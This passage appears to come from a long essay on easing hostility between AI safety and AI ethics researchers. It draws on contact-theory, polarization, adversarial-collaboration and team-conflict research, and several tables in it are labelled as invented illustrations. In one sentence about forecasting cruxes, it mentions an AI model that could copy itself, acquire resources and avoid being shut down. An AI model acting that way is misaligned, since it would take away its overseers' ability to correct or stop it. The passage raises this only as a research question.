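2. Safety and ethics researchers have considered reasons for their views about risk, so those views are not mistakes of that kind.
3. Their hostility comes from those views.
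4. Contact therefore has little to correct, and the hostility will survive it.

In the studies that Pettigrew and Tropp combined, increased knowledge explained much less of the link between contact and lower prejudice than reduced anxiety or increased empathy did. A researcher can become less anxious around people from the other field without changing any belief about AI.

The second step may be true of researchers' views about AI, but not of everything they believe about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the caricatures that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism and that ethics researchers deny what AI systems can do. Either is the kind of generalisation Allport meant, and a month in a mixed team could correct it.

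The third step has the largest gap. Two safety researchers can put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 50% and still get along, so disagreement alone doesn't produce dislike. People who dislike each other usually also believe something else, such as that the other person is dishonest or looks down on their work. Contact gives them a chance to check such beliefs.

Sometimes the further belief will be right. An ethics researcher might think safety researchers help AI companies advertise by exaggerating how powerful the companies' products are. If her new colleagues do that, she has good reason to keep resenting it. The critic is right about this part of the hostility, but nobody has measured how large a part it is.

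Nobody knows how much the two fields disagree either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position on each risk and remedy in the 163 papers that dealt closely with both fields. It labelled 71% of the positions as endorsing the risk or remedy, 26% as accepting it with qualifications and only 1.4% as contesting it. The last figure is hard to believe because it amounts to about 17 contested points, yet 32 of the papers were supposedly attempts to discredit the other field. The model may mostly have recorded the risks and remedies each author cared about and missed those the author dismissed.

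### Measuring the two separately

Researchers often measure animosity with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. A laboratory could ask members of its mixed teams to rate "people who work in AI safety" and "people who work in AI ethics". It could also ask how respectful they think people in the other field are towards their own field.

Disagreement needs different questions, such as what share of a £1 million grant should go to harms that AI systems are already causing. Members could also guess the average answer from the other field, because people can exaggerate a disagreement as well as have one. Two teams might produce figures like these, which are invented:

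| Measure | Both teams at the start | Team A after a year | Team B after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warmth towards the other field | 48 | 56 | 56 |
| Gap between the fields in the share for present harms | 40 points | 38 points | 10 points |
| Gap that members expect | 65 points | 42 points | 12 points |

Team A's members have warmed to the other field and have a better idea of how much they disagree with it, but they still disagree. Team B's members have warmed to it too, and they no longer disagree. They may have learnt something, or the senior members' opinion may have become awkward to question, so their manager should ask what evidence changed their minds. Only averages across many teams would be reliable.

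People can give different forecasts of catastrophe without disagreeing about the risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die whose sides are only partly known. One side has a star, and three others might. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and might answer 4/6 when asked whether one could. Two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 17% and 67% might therefore know the same things but be answering different questions. Asking each for a lower and an upper figure would help show whether they disagree.

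### Twelve minutes about a perfect day

*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, by Erik Santoro and David Broockman, reports experiments on whether the topic of a conversation affects animosity. In the first, in 2021, 478 Americans had a video call with a supporter of the other main party. They all spent about 12 minutes discussing what a perfect day would be like. Santoro and Broockman told some participants, chosen at random, which party their partner preferred, and didn't tell the rest.

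Participants who knew that their conversation partner supported the other party rated that party's voters 9 points warmer on a 100-point scale (0.34 SD). Santoro and Broockman estimated that this reversed about two decades of growing dislike between the parties. These participants were also more likely to think that the other party's voters respected their own (0.45 SD). Neither effect remained three months later.

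Both groups chatted with an opponent, so the 9 points measure the effect of knowing that the other person was an opponent, not the effect of having a conversation. Hewstone and Brown, who wanted group membership to stay visible during contact, would have expected this knowledge to matter.

The second experiment, with 338 people, repeated both versions and added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they each liked about their own party, and others discussed what they each disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer (0.41 SD), but neither political conversation had a significant effect. People who discussed what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to (−0.67 SD).

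Political conversations may still help. The estimate for discussing the other party's flaws was 0.15 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.38, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as that of the perfect-day conversation. Political opponents in Brazil became less hostile after their video calls, as did the Americans who chatted online about the 2020 election. It is also unclear why people in the second experiment who were told their partner's party became so much warmer after the perfect-day conversation, since they were not significantly more likely to say they had met an opponent after correction for multiple tests.

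Warmer feelings barely affected attitudes to democracy. In the first experiment, Santoro and Broockman found no reliable improvement on any of nine measures, including support for cooperation between the parties in Congress and willingness to reject a candidate from one's own party who broke democratic norms. Participants also did not become reliably warmer towards the other party's politicians. By analogy, a safety researcher who likes his ethics colleagues might still oppose a larger budget for them and think no better of the best-known critics of AI safety in their field.

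Members of a mixed team have to argue about their work, so they can't keep to topics like their perfect day for two years. In recordings of the second experiment, many people who heard an opponent criticise their party agreed with the criticism. Those assigned this topic later rated dialogue between the parties as more important (0.37 SD). This suggests that a team could open its first difficult meeting by asking each member to name a weakness in their own field's research, though nobody has tested this.

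### Opponents who agree

Conversations about disagreements may do little because people already expect opponents to disagree with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would change more when an opponent agreed with them or an ally disagreed. In September 2025, 1,983 American adults each discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly set whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it shared or opposed the participant's position. This would be hard to arrange with human partners, because people's opinions usually match their party's.

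Kim and colleagues compared each group with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. Before the conversations, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them cooler towards their own party. The agreeing chatbot from the other party also reduced how far apart participants thought the two parties were on the issue by 9.6 points, from an initial gap of 49.5.

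An opponent who disagreed as expected reduced the warmth gap by 3.0 points, which fit Kim and colleagues' theory less well. That effect disappeared when they counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. A direct comparison of surprising with unsurprising conversations favoured the theory, but they had not planned it in advance.

Participants found the surprising conversations less satisfying, and the benefits didn't last. At least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people who had met an ally who disagreed with them saw their party as further from their own position.

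Even so, the experiment helps answer the critic's third step, because participants' feelings changed while their own opinions on the issue stayed the same. Some of their hostility must therefore have depended on something other than the disagreement.

A chatbot can be made to express any opinion, but colleagues can only surprise each other with opinions they actually hold. A manager could look for such surprises by surveying everyone anonymously about a dozen policies and publishing the answers by field. The results might show that some safety researchers want to ban facial recognition in public places, or that some ethics researchers worry about losing control of AI. They could also show that the fields disagree as much as everyone thought.

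### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

None of these experiments was meant to settle a disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to settle one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organised it in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

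Half of the participants were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The other half were "sceptics": two experts and nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

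| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused only part of this small shift. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments was probably not the main obstacle, since Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's case well. But a reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

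Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly by 2030. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a discovery that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and without it her estimate would rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out at her present forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

At least half of each group had a crux about as informative as this one, or better, but the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the best questions for both was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For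 a typical pair with one person from each group, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

The participants learned more about why they disagreed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

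Such disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people must agree if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's conclusions, and know that everyone is rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that requiring identical starting assumptions is a problem in practice, and these two groups plainly didn't share theirs.

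Evidence can change strong beliefs when it bears on them directly. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites an experiment in which a chatbot substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by answering their specific claims with facts. Such facts are often available for past events, but not for what AI will do by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project is only a rough guide to safety and ethics researchers. Its sceptics didn't represent AI ethics, and participants debated how likely a catastrophe is, not whether present injustice should come first. AI has also advanced greatly since 2023, so the same people might give different forecasts today. But a mixed team would rarely spend 80 hours per person arguing about extinction, so its manager shouldn't expect ordinary contact to produce agreement about it. For both groups in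 the project, whether their own peers changed their minds was a highly informative crux, so members of a mixed team may also be influenced by peers outside it.

### Adversarial collaboration

Psychologists call this kind of project an adversarial collaboration. Usually, researchers with rival theories design a study together, agree beforehand on what each theory predicts and how to measure it, and publish the results jointly. Often a neutral arbiter settles disputes. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival claims about who is least willing to change their beliefs in response to evidence: people on the political right, people at both extremes, or neither side in particular. It reported two studies with 6,181 participants in total. An earlier version of the paper was subtitled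 "The Answer Depends on the Question".

Results like that seem to be typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 researchers from 13 such projects about their experience. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Most considered the work better than their usual research but harder, and the most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none.

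These answers are probably too favourable. Of the 87 researchers contacted, nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Tetlock and Clark, who took part in the study by Bowes and colleagues, have also promoted the method. The participants' advice is still useful. They recommend choosing opponents who are willing to learn, writing everything down, and including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory. Arbiters sometimes paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads.

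Safety and ethics researchers could use the method for disputes about facts. They might test the distraction argument on parliamentary debates, after agreeing which records to read and what pattern would count against each side. The method could not settle whether a possible catastrophe matters more than a present injustice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to share a vocabulary that separates factual disputes from conflicts of values. A team could start by labelling each item on a meeting's agenda as one or the other.

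### Reasons to keep the fields apart

Some disagreements may be worth preserving. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but they accept that a forced synthesis could dilute separate lines of inquiry and produce a false consensus. If two groups each have, for example, a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. Coming to share the same assumptions could raise that to as much as 30%.

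Harmony may also make researchers less willing to criticise each other. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, confrontation at its best exposes whose evidence people treat as authoritative and who decides what counts as "real" safety research. A researcher who works with the people she criticises may delete the harshest paragraph of her paper, even if it is also the most accurate. The risk is greater if contact makes the weaker group less likely to press its demands, as some of the evidence on equal status suggests it can.

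Both arguments are stronger objections to merging the fields than to reducing animosity between them. Researchers can like each other and still keep the separate methods and assumptions that independent research requires. Independent research also helps only if somebody compares the results, and most researchers in these fields never mention the other field in print. The adversarial collaborators offer some evidence that people can work together and remain critical. One told Isch and colleagues that the joint paper had left some disagreements unresolved, and many had become more sceptical of research in their own discipline. But they had chosen to work with an opponent, and friendship might reduce criticism more among researchers who dislike conflict.

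A laboratory could put a few people in a mixed team, leave the rest in their own fields, and require the mixed team to send its conclusions to critics who have never worked with it.

### Backing the same policy for different reasons

Researchers can also cooperate without settling their disagreements. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people concerned with near-term problems in AI and people concerned with long-term ones work together on selected policies while keeping their separate perspectives. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on the principle behind it.

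One of the sceptics in the forecasting project similarly thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This can't be true of every policy, since a very expensive precaution might be worth its cost at 25% but not at 1%. It is more plausible for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

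A simple calculation shows when such an alliance should hold. Suppose people back a policy if

r + b > c

where r is the value they place on the reduction in catastrophic risk, b is the benefit for people whom AI already harms, and c is the cost. A law requiring independent audits of AI systems has a cost of 20 and a benefit for people already harmed of 30, in arbitrary units. A safety researcher puts r at 100 and an ethics researcher puts it at 0, so both support the law. Then legislators exempt hiring programs, and b falls to 10. The safety researcher still supports the law (110 against 20), but the ethics researcher no longer does (10 against 20). She may well feel betrayed if he goes on campaigning for it, so they should agree in advance which amendments would end their cooperation.

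Independent oversight is a promising place for mixed teams to start, and some of the safety researchers' likeliest allies on auditing may be among their harshest critics. The numbers are small, but in the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified, 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confronted safety research dealt with the knowledge and powers that public oversight needs, compared with only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that bridged the two fields. Of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields, 13 dealt with the same topic.

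## Effects on the research a mixed team produces

A manager can't judge a mixed team's research by asking its members how they get along, because the work can be good or poor whether they argue or get on well. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) combined 116 studies of 8,880 work groups. Where members disagreed more about the task, they trusted one another less (a correlation of −0.45) and were less satisfied with the group (−0.24), but the group performed about as well as any other (−0.01).

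### Sharing information or forming camps

*Work group diversity and group performance* (Daan van Knippenberg and colleagues, 2004) describes two effects of mixing people with different backgrounds. A diverse team has more information to draw on, which helps if members tell each other what they know and work out together what it means. But members may also sort themselves into "us" and "them", and bias between the two groups then stops people from using what the other group knows.

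A mixed team might be testing a chatbot for school homework. A safety researcher notices that it behaves better when a message seems to come from a teacher, and an ethics researcher has found that pupils who are still learning English get short, unhelpful replies. They may discover that the chatbot uses spelling to guess who is writing, but only if they compare notes instead of each saving the finding for their own chapter.

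Contact could improve research by making people more willing to ask members of the other camp what they know. It would help little in a team whose members already talk freely or all know the same things.

The dividing effect has some support. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that people in demographically diverse teams sorted one another into categories more. On average, though, diversity is only weakly related to performance. Across 615 reports, teams whose members differed more in demography, job-related background or ways of thinking performed slightly better, but every correlation was below 0.1, so each kind of difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Few circumstances made the link much stronger.

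None of these figures concerns colleagues who disagree about what their field is for. Political diversity is a closer parallel, but Telkamp, Pahng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can't Stand Ya!* that there is little evidence on politically opposed employees who depend on each other's work.

### What the team argues about

Organisational psychologists distinguish four kinds of conflict in teams:

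- Task conflict is disagreement about the work itself, such as whether to test a model on real or invented conversations.
- Relationship conflict is personal friction. One member finds another sanctimonious, and she finds him smug.
- Process conflict concerns who does what and when, such as who has to label 4,000 transcripts.
- Status conflict concerns who ranks above whom.

The largest meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), combines 268 samples. The table compares its average correlations between conflict and team performance with those from two earlier reviews.

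| Kind of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart, 2003 | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | – | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | – | – | −0.38 |

Disagreement about the work, or task conflict, isn't good for a team on average, though managers have often heard that it is. Yuan and colleagues estimated that its correlation with performance varies a lot between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If those differences follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in about 38% of settings. The same calculation gives 14% for relationship conflict, 7% for process conflict and 1% for status conflict, though the last figure comes from only 15 samples.

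Task conflict did more harm when it occurred with relationship conflict, as de Wit had also found. It also did more harm in larger teams and in teams that made products or provided services. The correlations were about 0.29 more favourable when questionnaire items referred to debates and discussions than when they referred to conflicts and disagreements. Some of the apparent harm may therefore arise because some people call an argument a "conflict" only after it has gone badly.

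Poor performance could also cause conflict, because failure gives people something to quarrel about. The link between conflict and performance was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured both at the same time. In a study of 60 health-care teams, disagreements about the work turned into personal conflict only where members thought the team was doing badly.

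Neither de Wit nor Yuan and colleagues treated research teams as a separate category, so these results apply to safety and ethics researchers only by analogy. They still suggest that a manager could let the team argue freely about the design of a test, but settle in writing the order of authors and who does the dull jobs before work starts, since arguments over those rarely improve the research.

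### Faultlines

A team splits into camps more easily when several differences between its members coincide, creating a dividing line called a faultline. If all the safety researchers are senior computer scientists and all the ethics researchers are junior social scientists, every disagreement about method between the two groups is also a disagreement between senior and junior staff.

In 2003, Sherry Thatcher and her colleagues proposed a measure of how strong a faultline is. One tries every way of splitting the team into two subgroups, calculates the following ratio for each split, and keeps the largest:

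faultline strength = sum of squares between subgroups ÷ total sum of squares

The denominator of the ratio is the sum of the squared distances between each member's score and the team's average on each attribute. The numerator is the same sum, but with each member's score replaced by their subgroup's average. A ratio of 1 means the two subgroups are completely different and each is internally uniform.

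In a hypothetical team of eight, four people work in safety, four have computer science training and four are senior. If each attribute is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, its average is 0.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it. Each attribute therefore adds 8 × 0.5² = 2 to the total sum of squares, which comes to 6.

If the same four people score 1 on field, training and seniority, splitting the team by field also separates it completely by training and seniority. The sum between subgroups is then 6, and the measure is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. If each of the eight possible combinations occurs once, splitting by field gives two subgroups with the same mix of training and seniority. Only field then contributes to the sum between subgroups, so the measure is 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3. No other split gives a higher ratio.

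The table follows a manager who starts with the completely divided team and fills two vacancies.

| Team | Strength | Where the strongest faultline runs |
|---|---|---|
| All three attributes coincide | 1 | Between the fields |
| A senior computer scientist replaces one ethics researcher and works on ethics | 0.86 | Between three ethics researchers and everyone else, including the new colleague |
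| A junior philosopher also replaces one safety researcher and works on safety | 0.75 | Between senior computer scientists and the rest, whatever their field |
| Every combination occurs once | 0.33 | Equally along field, training or seniority |

Hiring one ethics researcher who can code, as many managers would probably do to bridge the fields, barely weakens the faultline by this measure and puts her on the safety researchers' side of it. Hiring people who are atypical of their field on both sides weakens it more, and the largest gain comes when training and seniority no longer coincide either. There may be few safety researchers without technical training, so seniority is probably the easiest attribute to change. A manager could appoint a senior ethics researcher and a junior safety researcher.

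The calculation depends on which attributes one counts, and it gives them equal weight. If team members care only about who went to which university, a strength of 0.33 based on field, training and seniority is not reassuring.

*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), the best-known meta-analysis on whether faultlines do harm, has been retracted, so nobody should rely on its estimates. *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combines 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It distinguishes dormant faultlines, which exist in a team's composition, from activated ones, which members notice and act on. Dormant faultlines were associated with more conflict but had no direct link with performance or satisfaction. Performance was worse where faultlines became activated. When the analysis accounted for activation, teams with dormant faultlines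 shared and discussed information somewhat more. Thatcher and Patel also worked on this newer meta-analysis, so a check by other researchers would be welcome.

If the finding holds, a manager who can't change a team's composition can still try to keep its faultline dormant, for example by seating people by task and not giving one field a bonus or a separate meeting. This partly conflicts with the advice to keep members' fields visible so that goodwill toward them spreads to the whole field. One compromise is to mention people's fields when a task needs their expertise and ignore them in decisions about pay, credit and seating.

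### Costs and rewards of crossing disciplines

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded to bring disciplines together. In 2005 they reported that projects spread over several universities were less well coordinated and produced fewer good results than projects at a single university. The number of disciplines had a much smaller negative effect. In a 2007 study of 491 projects, they again found that projects involving more universities produced fewer results, partly because those teams did less to coordinate their work.

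Distance between institutions may therefore hinder a joint project more than the difference between the fields does. A mixed team inside one laboratory avoids this problem, but a company's safety team working with a university's ethics group faces it, and the two groups must also agree on who may see the model and who may publish.

Mixed teams may find it harder to get funding. In 2016, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua reported on 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council over five years. They scored each by how many fields it covered and how distant those fields were from one another. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. Panels might be biased against such proposals, or the proposals might be weaker, and the data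 aren't enough to tell which.

Later studies give a more hopeful picture of what happens to people who persist:

- Erin Leahey and colleagues (2017) followed almost 900 scientists at research centres and found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but attracted more citations.
- Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 44,419 British research grants. Researchers with grants from several disciplines had less impact than matched specialists in the short run, but won more funding in the long run.
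- Sidney Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied about 129,000 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals. Journals were slightly more likely to accept papers that drew on the literature of several fields, and slightly less likely to accept papers whose topic crossed fields.

The last result suggests that a mixed team might do better with a paper that draws on both fields to address a recognisable safety or ethics question than with one presented as a bridge between them. However, citations and grants measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of it even if its conclusions are wrong.

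In a 2015 report, the US National Academies listed seven features that make team science difficult, including diverse membership, the need to integrate specialised knowledge, goals that don't match, and tasks that make people depend on each other. A good mixed team has at least three of these by design. The Academies' 2025 report, *The Science and Practice of Team Science*, discusses what teams, universities and funders can do about such difficulties. A mixed research team may well be slower at first than two separate ones, as the mixed teams in the Indian bakery were.

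### A benchmark score and ten interviews

The hardest arguments in a mixed team are likely to be about evidence. In a hypothetical case, a charity runs a chatbot that advises people in debt. A safety researcher tests it on 1,000 invented questions and finds that it answers 96% acceptably. An ethics researcher interviews ten users and learns that two stopped paying rent because the chatbot told them to clear a credit card first.

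Each finds a real weakness in the other's work when he says that ten people prove nothing and she says that his score is meaningless to someone facing eviction.

With 1,000 questions, chance alone would move the benchmark score by only about 1.2 points in either direction. But the score measures only how the chatbot handles questions like those on the list, and none of them was about which debt to pay first. More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not expose the problem.

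Ten interviews are nearly useless for estimating how common a problem is. Even if the interviewees were a random sample of users, two cases in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They are much better at finding out that a problem exists. If it affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen users has had it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

For a problem that affects one user in a hundred, the chance of interviewing someone affected is only about 10%. Interviewers can improve those odds by looking for people whom the chatbot has harmed, but then the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. They can still show how the harm came about, which a score can't. For example, they might reveal that both users had listed their debts in order of interest rate and the chatbot had just worked down the list.

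Bo and colleagues heard most of these complaints in their interviews, though not always from the side one would expect. A technical researcher in industry called benchmark scores from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary", and the non-profit manager who wanted more evidence from people said the existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed. Other complaints were more predictable. A technical student thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and a sociotechnical researcher blamed an "obsession with scaling" for the neglect of small studies.

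Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, which they call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity in ethics research are often too vague for an engineer to act on. A good interview study partly answers this complaint because it can produce specific instructions, such as "Don't tell people to stop paying rent."

Some of the clash may come from unfamiliarity. Bo and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate obstacles from 0 to 4. Uncertainty about the methods averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers, while doubts about whether such research is useful or robust averaged 1.1 in both groups. On this evidence, not knowing how to do the work holds technical researchers back more than thinking it worthless. The survey probably understates their doubts, though, because it reached too few sceptics.

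Explainable AI shows what can go wrong when the two kinds of evidence are kept separate. Researchers developed methods for explaining a system's outputs, assuming that explanations would help people use the system well. When others tested this with users, explanations sometimes made people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that research on AI safety and ethics will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

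The debt team could put its two kinds of evidence in sequence:

1. The ethics researcher uses her interviews to define a bad answer, which one technical interviewee called "the really hard part".
2. The safety researcher writes 100 new questions about which debt to pay first.
3. They run the chatbot on the new questions and find that it answers only 55 of them acceptably.
4. The charity corrects the chatbot, and the team goes back to new users to see whether the advice now works for them.

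Adding the new questions to the old ones would give an overall score of 92%, which still looks respectable, so the team should report the 55% on the new questions separately. The two researchers need to agree only on which question each method can answer, not on whether one method is better in general.

A team can also go through these steps for show. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for studies that include a few participants to look well grounded but don't take the care needed to learn anything from them. Examples would be a safety paper with five hurried interviews in its appendix, or an ethics paper that quotes a benchmark the team never examined.

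### Joint projects in print

Researchers from both fields have published together. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, appeared at FAccT, an ethics conference, in 2023. Its 22 authors included safety researchers, and it applied the focus on social harm typical of that conference to a safety subject, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, from Google DeepMind, is another example. Bo and colleagues are a partial example, since all six have done research with human participants and three, including the lead author, also work on technical AI safety.

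Roytburg and Miller calculated that 5% of the papers in their collection account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of ties within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Both results are limited by the weaknesses of the keyword labels behind them, and neither measures the quality of the papers that connect the fields.

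The published papers show that people from both fields can finish a project together and get it past reviewers, but not that the result was better than what the same people would have produced apart. Teams that fell out halfway left no paper to examine, and those that finished seldom describe what they argued about. The adversarial collaborators who praised their joint work were judging their own papers.

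### How to test whether the research is better

A mixed team of six will probably find more kinds of flaw in an AI system than six safety researchers would, because its members know about more kinds. A fair test would compare the mixed team with three safety researchers and three ethics researchers who work separately and then combine their lists. An employer who already employs researchers from both fields needs this comparison to decide whether to put them on one team.

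In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed that people brainstorming in groups came up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, once the researchers had pooled the individual lists and removed duplicates. Much of the loss came from having to wait while others spoke. A mixed team could have the same problem, particularly if higher-status members do most of the talking.

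An experimenter could plant 20 flaws in a test system. Eight would be of a kind that safety researchers usually look for and eight of a kind that ethics researchers usually look for. The other four would be visible only to someone who combined the two, such as a monitor that delays requests from people with limited English. Judges who didn't know which team had written a report would count the flaws it described. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

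| Flaws found | Separate teams, lists combined | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Typical safety flaws (of 8) | 6 | 5 |
| Typical ethics flaws (of 8) | 6 | 5 |
| Flaws that need both kinds of knowledge (of 4) | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 20) | 12 | 13 |

The totals are almost the same, but the mixed team is worth having if the three extra flaws are the dangerous ones. If they are trivial, the employer would do better to keep the teams apart and have them exchange reports. The experimenter would need many teams, since one talented person could easily account for a difference of one flaw. But counting flaws takes an afternoon, so researchers wouldn't have to wait years for citations. If team members also filled in a questionnaire about the other field before and after the experiment, researchers could see whether the teams that got on best also found the most flaws.
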